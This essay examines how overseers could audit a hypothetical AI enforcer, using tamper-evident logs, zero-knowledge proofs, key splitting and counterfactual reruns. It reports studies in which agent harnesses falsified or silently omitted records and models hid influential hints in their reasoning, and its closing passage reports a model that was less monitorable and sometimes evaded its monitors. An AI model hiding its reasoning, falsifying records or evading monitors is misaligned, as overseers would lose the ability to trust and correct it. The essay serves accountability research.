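In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an official later edits entry 500 to insert a judge's approval, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 breaks the match with entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. An official who controls the whole log could still rewrite everything after entry 500, so an outsider must keep a recent hash to check the log against. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that keeps its audit chain away from the computer running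 the agent, acknowledges the same limit.

Checking a chain is slow because an auditor has to follow it link by link. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that proving one event belonged to a chained log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype used a version of the Merkle tree and needed only 3 kilobytes.

To build a Merkle tree, the operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. Suppose the log has eight entries and the student's is the fourth. The operator can prove that her entry is there by giving her lawyer the entry and three other hashes:

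1. The lawyer hashes her entry.
2. He joins the result to the hash of entry 3 and hashes the pair, which gives a hash covering entries 3 and 4.
3. He joins that to the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and hashes again.
4. He joins that to the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and hashes once more.

If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log exactly as he sees it, and he has learned nothing readable about the other seven entries. (Publishing hashes of secret data safely requires the extra protection of cryptographic commitments.) Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings take a log from one entry to about 1.07 billion, so a proof for one entry among a billion needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Working systems add some overhead, as the 3-kilobyte figure suggests.

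A similar proof, called a "consistency proof", shows that the log has only grown. If the log had four entries last week and has eight now, the auditor hashes last week's root together with the hash covering entries 5 to 8. If the result matches the new root, nobody has altered the first four. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes, by the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

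Delays and storage costs would not justify leaving information out of such a log. In tests on mostly synthetic activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that logging an event typically added a delay of 48 millionths of a second and that each entry took up 512 bytes. A billion entries of that size would take up 512 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The enforcer's entries would be larger, but a government with enough money to monitor everyone could also pay to store them.

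### Two versions of the same log

An operator can also keep two logs. The enforcer could show the inspectorate a version in which a judge approved the student's detention, and show the court a version that never mentions her. Engineers call this a split view. Each version would pass every check described so far. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log in this way, neither the hash chain nor the tree revealed it. They caught every fork by comparing the forked log with roots already published on a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator cannot rewrite. They estimated the cost at about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

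Certificate Transparency is the best working precedent for logs that outsiders check. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate from a certification authority, a company that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. A mistaken or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same model to the actions of AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

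A known weakness of this system is the split view, in which a log shows inconsistent versions to different readers. Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party because it could do this. The usual remedy is for readers to compare the signed roots they have received. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) explains that two different signed roots for a log of the same size are strong evidence of misbehaviour. If the sizes differ, the readers ask for a consistency proof, which a log that has split cannot produce.

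Comparing roots after the fact might come too late for someone in detention. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) adds outside "witnesses" that can prevent a split view. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes, a witness signs a new root only after checking that the root is consistent with those it signed before. If courts and inspectors accept only roots signed by more than half of the witnesses, a split view would require at least one witness to sign two conflicting versions.

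This arrangement would suit an enforcer well because witnesses handle only hashes, so a university, a foreign parliament or a rival government could act as one without security clearance or access to secrets. The powers that founded the enforcer would be good candidates because they would distrust one another. But a witness's signature covers only the log's growth, so a government could get honest signatures from every witness on a log full of false entries.

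### Why an unaltered log can still be false

The software that runs an AI agent is called a "harness", and in current systems it also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave one harness a hash chain and then made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

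Records can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used harness called SWE-agent, run exactly as released, blocked actions the model had requested and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading often misses tampering. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and asked people and AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the untouched ones. The AI model that best told the two apart flagged 49 per cent and 5 per cent, respectively. These were records of short programming tasks, and a judge might do better with familiar material, but would still have no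 obvious way to notice a page missing from the student's file.

Zhao proves a more general limit. Suppose the enforcer claims that a court approved every detention in March, and its log shows 100 detentions with 100 court orders. If it had also detained a 101st person without an order and logged nothing, its log would look exactly the same, so no method that relies on the log alone can confirm the claim, however strong the cryptography. A single proven detention is enough to disprove the claim if the court's registry is complete and contains no order for it.

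If the registry has lost its records for that day, Zhao would call the student's case "undecidable" and treat the loss as a separate failure. An auditor should answer that way, but the answer is bad for the student if it lets the enforcer escape liability. A legislature could require courts to presume that a detention was unlawful when a required record is missing. This would give the enforcer's operators a reason to preserve their records.

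### Forcing missing entries into the open

One remedy is to build equipment that acts on an order only if it comes with a receipt from the log. Certificate Transparency was intended to work this way, with browsers rejecting certificates that no log had recorded. A newer draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), builds the logging into the certificate itself. Similarly, a bank's computers would freeze an account, and a laboratory's locks would seal a door, only if the enforcer's order came with proof of a matching log entry that enough witnesses had signed.

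This would be a strong control over interventions that depend on machines, but a weaker one where people carry them out, because an officer can detain the student without authorization from a computer. In Certificate Transparency, a log first returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and anyone can demand proof later. An enforcer that had to act within seconds might also have to rely on such a promise, and if it were false, this would come to light only after the arrest.

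The equipment also needs maintenance. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* pages warn about apps that rely on an outdated list of logs. That list now includes two stand-in logs whose signing keys are freely available, so anyone can make an unlogged certificate pass the apps' checks. A laboratory lock that nobody had updated for five years could have the same flaw.

Receipts for interventions would not reveal surveillance that led to no intervention. Databases could require a receipt for each query, but the enforcer could still search copies it already held. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their log is complete. For future work, they suggest routing every action through protected hardware that can prove it is running the published software, but this would not help if someone stole the hardware's keys.

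Another remedy is a second record that the enforcer doesn't write. Dai and colleagues placed a logger outside the harness, where it recorded all traffic with the AI model, every program started and every file changed. They compared this record with the harness's own. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a fabrication or a rewrite. With all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

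In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers cut these false alarms to one by adding exemptions, some of them after seeing the data. An enforcer's log would have many more formats and odd cases than records of programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so its overseers should expect to spend a long time adjusting the comparison.

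It also matters where the outside logger sits. In a further experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the record received them. The log of the model's traffic therefore showed a pass, but the log of programs run still showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, if someone fed the enforcer a false supplier order, a perfect record of its inputs and outputs would repeat the error, and only the supplier's own books would reveal it.

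An enforcer's second record would come from bodies it didn't control: the airline's list of the queries it answered, the airport's custody register, and the bank's record of frozen accounts. Keeping those bodies independent would be hard. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness cannot reach the outside log and that whoever runs the log is honest. To test the second assumption, they retrieved the AI company's copies of 708 exchanges, and all matched the log. An enforcer with the economic and military dominance imagined in *AGI and Lock-in* might leave nobody able to keep such a copy. Every extra record also holds more private information about the student, and Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the check requires.

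Detained people could provide a further check. Each could get a numbered, signed receipt, and their lawyer could then demand proof that the log contained the matching entry. If the operator failed to produce that proof, the lawyer would have evidence against it without having to win an argument about secret data. Website owners similarly look for unexpected certificates, but they can search a public log and are free to complain. A detained person may have no phone, and colleagues who weren't flagged would have no receipt to check.

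Surveillance would remain the enforcer's hardest power to check. Interventions leave traces in locks, bank accounts and people's lives, but a search of data the enforcer already holds may leave a trace only in its own computers. To record these searches, an independent logging system would have to run on those computers under an inspectorate's control.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a logging duty that might seem to cover much of this. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include several in law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*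 page.

For most systems, the Act sets purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks, but doesn't specify what they must record. But if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. That covers perhaps half of what the court would need in the student's case, leaving out the score, the rule and the alternatives. Zhao also objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a disputed claim, or who should write them.

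Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for secret decisions, given that Agron Hasbajrami waited thirteen years for his ruling on Section 702. But keeping everything for decades would also be dangerous, because the log would become a detailed history of innocent people's lives. The *aiAuthZ* system offers a partial compromise by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their hashes and outcomes, so the chain can still be verified. A court could still confirm that the enforcer had flagged the student, but couldn't find out why.

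These duties might not apply to an enforcer at all, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A government would almost certainly describe a weapons-ban enforcer that way. If the police also used the system for ordinary crime, the student could argue that its use was not exclusively for those purposes, but could spend years litigating the point. A legislature that wanted an enforcer to keep these records would have to require them in the law that created the enforcer, and name the outside bodies that must keep the second copy.

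## How could overseers check secret data without exposing it?

Publishing an enforcer's records would expose innocent people's private lives and warn violators. Some entries might also help a reader make a weapon, an example of what Bostrom calls an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information. But if the operators keep the records secret, nobody outside, including overseers, can tell whether they followed the rules.

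The usual compromise is to give a few trusted inspectors full access. They then hold the same dangerous information, and someone has to watch them. Cryptographers have found ways to check certain facts about secret data without seeing the data, so people without clearance, including foreign governments and the public, could take part in oversight. These methods work only for questions a computer can settle.

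### Structured transparency

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call the general idea "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about the contents.

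Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Once someone has a copy of a record, no technical limit stops them from misusing it. Facts are also bundled together, so a driver's licence shown as proof of age also reveals a name and address. And an inspector who sees everything in order to prevent misuse could also misuse it. They think technology can ease all three problems, though they doubt that anyone can fully solve the copying problem. They divide the task into five parts, which would apply to an enforcer roughly as follows.

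| Part | What it guarantees | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data without seeing it | Inspectors test the flag without reading her purchases |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from a result to the data | A published count of flags doesn't identify her |
| Input verification | The data came from the claimed source | The airline really supplied the flight records |
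| Output verification | The computation ran as claimed | The approved software produced her score |
| Flow governance | The agreed parties control any change to the rules | No ministry can widen the search alone |

Output privacy is easy to overlook. Suppose an overseer may only ask for totals, and asks how many of the seven people in the student's laboratory the enforcer has flagged. If the answer is one, and the total without the student is zero, the overseer has learned that the enforcer flagged the student. Differential privacy strictly limits how much anyone can learn this way by adding a small random error to each answer.

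Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", lists more practical controls in *Security without Dystopia*. A query budget limits how many questions investigators can ask, which rules out mass surveillance. A query filter allows only certain questions, such as those about an open case. A time window seals old records, or holds back sensitive ones until they are safe for overseers to examine. Multi-key permission requires several parties to approve a sensitive act. Drexler points out that some of these controls are familiar. Census offices restrict queries, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites but limited how often inspectors came and what they could see.

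Drexler also sketches a system for detecting threats such as bioterrorism. AI examines detailed data inside a secure boundary and can follow any clue, but may report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators then ask a limited number of questions about the case, and strong evidence gives them access to more data, much as a subpoena would. He acknowledges that building such a system at scale would be complex and that people would need good reasons to trust it.

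The sketch is an imperfect fit for an enforcer because it limits only what people can learn from the AI, on the assumption that people make the final decisions. An enforcer that acted on its own findings could have the student detained without any investigator using up a query, so its actions would need limits too. Drexler considers it an advantage that the AI would report a threat "without exposing all the clues that led to their discovery". That would protect the other people in the data, but it would also leave the student's lawyer with very little evidence to challenge.

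Bostrom would apply the multi-key idea to the whole system, so that it could operate only with permission from several independent parties. He worries about "turnkey totalitarianism", where the builders of a surveillance system use it with restraint but a later government could turn it against the population. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to building a system that works well and is also "somewhat resistant" to such a takeover, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

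### A design for sealed court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a detailed design for overseeing sealed court orders. American judges order technology companies to hand over data about suspects, and often seal the orders so that the company may not tell the suspect. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Fraud is also possible. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

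In the design, judges, agencies and companies post entries to a public append-only log. The entries rely on three cryptographic tools.

A cryptographic commitment locks in the text of a secret document without revealing it. The judge adds a long random number to the text of the order, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Court orders follow standard wording, so without the random number a suspect could hash likely orders until one matched. The judge later releases the text and the random number, and anyone can repeat the hash and compare the results. According to MIT News, the public can then be sure that the court has released the correct document in full. Each entry also gives the date when secrecy ends, so people know when to ask for the order.

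Published commitments stay public, so future computers might break them and reveal secrets such as how to make a weapon. For cases like national security, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. The Pedersen commitment is one such scheme. The prototype Frankle's team built used SHA-256 hashes, which lack this protection.

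A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information, as the UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation explains. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a woman claims that they differ. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

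Frankle and colleagues use a version in which the prover publishes one short file that anyone can check without asking the prover questions. An agency can prove that the email address in its secret request matches the one in a judge's secret order. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the address matches one in a larger set, such as the past month's orders. The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced such a proof, because no judge had posted a matching order.

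Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three courts ordered 4, 7 and 2 detentions last month and want to publish only the total. Each court splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it and sends one share to each of three offices.

| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Secret number |
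|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 15 | −20 | 9 | 4 |
| Court B | −3 | 18 | −8 | 7 |
| Court C | 11 | 5 | −14 | 2 |
| Sum the office announces | 23 | 3 | −13 | Total: 13 |

The three announced sums add up to 13, the correct total, but no office has seen any court's number. Real systems draw the shares from an enormous range, so a single share reveals nothing about the original number. In the American design, each judge would split her figures among the twelve regional appeals courts, and the figures would stay secret as long as at least one court kept its shares private.

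The prototype was fast enough for this purpose. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if the proof hid the relevant order among 1,000 others. The twelve courts added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in less than 20 seconds, whereas a version in which all the judges computed together took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year. But Frankle and colleagues ran these tests on a single computer with random numbers, and no court is known to use the system.

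The fast proofs also require someone to generate keys from random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Several institutions can generate the keys jointly, as the cryptocurrency Zcash did, so that the keys are sound if at least one participant was honest. This would suit an enforcer founded by rival powers, because each could take part and would then need to trust only itself.

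### Applying it to the student's detention

Suppose that a court secretly authorised the student's detention for up to two days, and she spent three weeks in a cell. The steps would be:

1. The court posts a commitment to its order, which contains her name, the measure and the two-day limit. It puts the random number in the secret order so that the enforcer's operators can use it in their proofs.
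2. The operators post a commitment to the instruction they sent to the airport, with a proof that the name and measure match an order from the past month.
3. The detention centre posts a commitment to her arrival and release times, with a proof that the stay was within the limit.
4. Each month the courts jointly compute how many people the enforcer detained and how many stayed longer than a week.
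5. When secrecy ends, the court gives her lawyer the order and the random number, and he checks them against the commitment from the first step.

The third step would fail because no valid proof exists that three weeks is less than two days. Anyone watching the log could see that something had gone wrong without learning who she was or why the enforcer had flagged her. Frankle and colleagues built proofs that two secrets match, and suggested proofs that one secret is less than another as a natural extension.

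That result depends on honest record-keeping by people who might have reasons to lie. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the procedure, and treat agencies and companies as potential cheats. Each can catch the other cheating. For example, a company can see when an agency's request doesn't match its log entry. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post matching false entries. In the student's case, the operators and the detention centre could claim that she left after two days. Frankle and colleagues would leave such cases to a judge who later sees the evidence in a trial. An enforcer's detentions might never lead to a trial, so the student's own signed custody receipt would matter more.

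The log can also reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet district, just knowing that a particular judge has approved surveillance could alert a criminal gang. They propose letting a judge sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. An enforcer would probably need this everywhere, since banned weapons work is rare and a single new entry could warn the people it concerned.

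### Secret rules and secret lists

The court's order sets a simple limit, but the rule that led to the student's flag is itself secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a system that lets officials prove to the public that a secret record complies with a secret rule. It also prevents them from backdating records and makes them account for deletions. In one variant, an agency has to pay a fee if its records reveal a violation, but the records still stay private.

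With such a system, the enforcer's operators would have to commit to a pattern and a threshold before using them, so they could not detain the student first and invent a rule to fit her afterwards. But the public would learn only that the enforcer had followed some rule. A rule that flagged everyone with family abroad would also pass this check, so someone has to read the rule and approve it.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) examines how outsiders could check a secret list. The list is used by software that compares people's private photos with known child abuse images, without revealing the list to users or photos that don't match to the company. Apple proposed such a system in 2021. It would have reported a user only if the number of matches passed a threshold, according to Bellare's security analysis of the design. Critics feared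 that someone could quietly add other material to the list, and Apple later dropped the plan.

Scheffler and colleagues propose cryptographic methods for three public checks. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, the company can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it, and users eventually find out about false matches. An enforcer could use all three. Scientific academies from rival countries could certify a list of dangerous DNA sequences. A vaccine laboratory could ask for proof that a sequence it works with isn't listed. Overseers would have to limit such requests, because anyone who could ask about every sequence could reconstruct the list. The student's colleagues would learn about mistaken matches that never led to an arrest. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

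SecureDNA already uses a secret list of this kind to guard against biological weapons. It screens orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazardous sequences. The manufacturer never sees the database, and SecureDNA never sees the order. Several servers each hold part of the key, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't get the whole key. The known weaknesses lie outside the core mathematics. The servers and the database had no way to tell who was contacting them, and with the help of one corrupted server, an attacker could have got around the query limits that protect the list. Drexler's query budget therefore depends on the system's ability to tell who is sending the queries. People can also avoid SecureDNA's screening by using a laboratory that doesn't screen, or by buying their own synthesis machine for less than $50,000.

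These methods also work better on lists than they would on an enforcer's judgements. A DNA sequence is either on the list or not, but a system that learns from data has no list of suspicious combinations for anyone to certify. The closest equivalent would be to test the model and then certify it.

### Five keys out of seven

Multi-key permission means that several bodies must agree before anyone can unlock the remaining secrets. For example, the enforcer could encrypt names, and seven bodies could each hold one share of the key, perhaps two courts, two legislatures, an inspectorate and two foreign governments. Any five of them together could unlock a name.

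The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and five points determine a curve of the fourth degree. With fewer points, infinitely many lines or curves would fit. The key is the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each body holds one point on the curve. Any five bodies can reconstruct the curve and find the key, while four learn nothing about it.

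When unlocking a name takes five of the seven bodies, any three can keep it secret by refusing, but any five can unlock everything by colluding. At least five must also be reachable when the enforcer needs them. If each is independently reachable with probability 0.9, the chance of that is 0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1², or about 0.974. A higher threshold would make collusion harder, but fewer refusals or absences would be enough to block access.

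| Shares needed | Refusals that block access | Colluders who defeat it | Chance of reaching enough holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 6 | 85.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 7 | 47.8% |

Five of seven looks like a sensible compromise, but it would still fail about once in 39 attempts, which is a lot if a dangerous discovery leaves only hours to act. The real failure rate could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that the bodies become unreachable independently. A war or a large cyberattack could cut off several at once, when a weapons ban is under most strain. Collusion isn't independent either, so the scheme gives outsiders little protection if five of the bodies belong to one military alliance.

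Under Bostrom's arrangement, the system needs the keyholders' consent to operate, so three governments that planned to break the ban could switch the enforcer off. If the enforcer instead runs until five bodies agree to stop it, three governments that benefit from its abuses can keep it going. Because one threshold can't solve both problems, it would probably be better to set a low threshold for pausing a single intervention, such as the student's detention, and a higher one for suspending the whole system.

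Unlocking the student's file also brings back the copying problem, since the five bodies that decrypt it can each keep a copy. They could avoid this by using their shares in a multi-party computation, which would give them the answer to one agreed question about the file without decrypting it for anyone.

### What a proof can't settle

All of these proofs require exact rules, such as "the name on the instruction matches the name on the order". "The response was proportionate" is too vague to prove this way. A legislature could replace it with an exact rule, such as that nobody with a score below 5 per cent may spend more than 48 hours in custody. The operators could then prove that they had complied, but people would still have to decide whether 48 hours was fair.

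False data can pass every test, just as it can sit in an unaltered log, and a supplier's digital signature would confirm only where a record came from. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) explores a partial remedy for location data. It examines whether someone could prove where a person or device was, or wasn't, without revealing anything more. One suggested use is checking that a particular device is not in Antarctica, where a treaty forbids nuclear weapons. Another is a private alibi, which the student could use to show that she was nowhere near a suspect site without revealing the rest of her movements. But if the proof came from her phone, the enforcer could reply that she had left it at home.

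The proofs also don't cover anything the operators never commit to. Frankle and colleagues suggest using their system for the American surveillance court. It could have confirmed that the FBI's logged searches followed the rules, but it would have missed the unlogged filtering.

Proving that an AI model ran correctly is possible in principle, since some systems can handle any computation on secret data, according to the UN handbook. Such a proof would be far more demanding than anything in the court design, where a proof that opened just two commitments could need a key file of hundreds of megabytes. Even a proof that took little computation would establish only that the approved model gave the student a score of 1.3 per cent, not that two orders, a borrowed machine and two trips abroad were a reasonable basis for suspecting her.

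Proofs could also make a bad system look respectable. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could keep people's data perfectly encrypted while processing it and still use the results to manipulate them. They say people should ask "ideal for whom?" when anyone describes an information flow as ideal. A government that could prove its enforcer had followed every rule would be tempted to treat that as proof that the rules were just.

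## How could an overseer find out why the AI acted?

A cryptographic proof could confirm that the approved software gave the biology student a score of 1.3 per cent, but it wouldn't explain why. People who ask for an explanation may want different things. An engineer wants to know which facts in the student's file pushed her score over the threshold. A judge wants a legal justification for treating her as a suspect. A legislature may care most that people with similar files get the same treatment.

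The enforcer's actual reason for flagging someone can differ from a reason that would justify the flag. The student's nationality might have caused the flag even though her orders and the borrowed machine would have justified one under the approved rule. Or the enforcer might apply a rule consistently to everyone even though no court would accept the rule.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, concentrate on consistency, which they call "procedural regularity". They want computer systems to come with four guarantees:

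- the same rule decided every case;
- the operators fixed and recorded the rule before they knew whom it would affect;
- an overseer who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random inputs.

They say that none of this makes the rule a good one. They also doubt that publishing a system's code would help much. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read. With machine learning, a reviewer can see from the code how the system learned, but not the rule it learned from the data.

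Courts tend to ask for a justification. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose annual Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court sided with her because the contractor disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor an "individualized rationale" for the result. The contractor may well have applied its formula to everyone in the same way, but that would not have resolved the court's objection.

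### Rerunning the student's file

An overseer could give a saved copy of the enforcer the student's file with one fact changed, such as her nationality or her employer, and see whether it still flags her. The copy could decide her case again without remembering the first decision, which a human officer who detained her couldn't do.

The copy has to be exact. Kroll and colleagues point out that many programs take the starting point for their random choices from the clock, and that a program can behave differently when other software on the same computer changes. The operators would need to save these details too. If the enforcer kept learning from new cases, they would need to save a copy after every update. To check the copy, the overseer should first run the unchanged file. If the score isn't 1.3 per cent, something is missing from the copy, and comparisons made with it won't mean much.

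Suppose that it does match, and the overseer then gets these invented results:

| Version of the file | Score | Over the 1 per cent threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3% | Yes |
| Different nationality | 0.8% | No |
| Drug company as employer instead of a university | 1.2% | Yes |
| Second supplier order removed | 0.9% | No |
| First supplier's out-of-stock notice added | 0.7% | No |

The test shows that this version of the software would not have flagged this student if her file had listed the other nationality and everything else had stayed the same. No interview with a human officer could establish as much. The last row is also useful because it identifies a record that the enforcer should have consulted but didn't.

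But the test doesn't make nationality the only cause. Removing the second order also lifts the flag, so the operators could truthfully blame the order, and her lawyer her nationality. The law has to decide which cause matters. If a statute forbade any use of nationality, it would be no defence that the enforcer also needed the second order to flag her.

A rerun is weaker evidence when the score doesn't change. If the score had stayed at 1.3 per cent, the system could still have inferred much the same thing from the flights in her file to the country where her family lives. The overseer could change the flights too, but would then be testing a different traveller, and travel might be a legitimate ground for suspicion. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often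 originates in society and not in the code.

Testing one fact at a time can also miss facts that mattered. If either of her trips was enough to raise the flag, removing just one would make no difference, so both would look irrelevant. The overseer would have to change facts in combination. Twenty facts that can each be present or absent give just over a million versions of a file, which a computer could test. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years at a thousand versions a second.

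The calculation is harder if the enforcer sometimes gives different answers to the same file, as systems built on language models often do. Suppose the overseer runs each version 100 times, and the enforcer flags the original 62 times and the version with a different nationality 41 times. The 21-point gap is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and nationality clearly raised her risk of being flagged. But 41 of the 62 flags would presumably have happened anyway, so there is about a one in three chance that nationality caused hers. A civil court that required proof on the balance of probabilities could therefore find against her, even though the system was biased against people of her nationality.

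Randomness can also help a corrupt operator rig the result. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone can run a program repeatedly until it gives the answer they want, then present that run as the only one. If a single run had a 5 per cent chance of flagging the student, 50 runs would produce at least one flag about 92 per cent of the time. Kroll and colleagues' fourth guarantee is meant to prevent this. The operators could meet it by committing to the random inputs before anyone opens the student's file, provided that no single operator chose those inputs.

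To judge consistency, an overseer needs many files. The overseer could take 10,000 past cases, change only the nationality in each, and count the flags that appear or vanish. That would reveal a general bias much better than the student's file could. Kroll and colleagues caution that such tests still reveal little about untried inputs, even ones that differ only slightly, and that no method of testing can settle every question about every program. They would rather have designers build in the guarantee from the start. For example, designers could prove that the part of the enforcer that calculates the score never receives a nationality field. The proof would cover every possible file, but the system could still guess nationality from the flights.

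### Reading what the model wrote

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning, known as a "chain of thought", before they answer. Reading it would be far easier than running thousands of altered files, but it helps only if the text is faithful, meaning it mentions what influenced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer, or information that the model had apparently obtained improperly. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the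 hint tended to be longer, so an overseer shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

If the enforcer behaved like those models, its reasoning about the student might cover her orders and the borrowed machine at length without mentioning her nationality. The researchers could only tell that the hints mattered because they had also run the questions without them, which is a counterfactual rerun.

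Newer results vary widely. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

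It also matters whether the overseer sees these models' working notes or only the separate answer they then write for the user. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the notes acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That seems a lot to conclude from keywords, since a model may leave something out of its answer merely to be brief. Whatever the reason, a court that received only the enforcer's finished explanation would be missing the notes, which are more informative.

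The AI may even have decided before it wrote the notes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing as though they were still working it out.

Some researchers think that counting mentions is the wrong test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model can also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) offers a better method, restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing how the spread of final answers changes. This could help distinguish a hint that produced one bad step from a bias that built up subtly over many sentences. With the student's file, an overseer might restart the enforcer just before it first called her travel suspicious and count how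 often it reached the same conclusion.

An AI's written reasoning may be getting harder to use, whether or not it is faithful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

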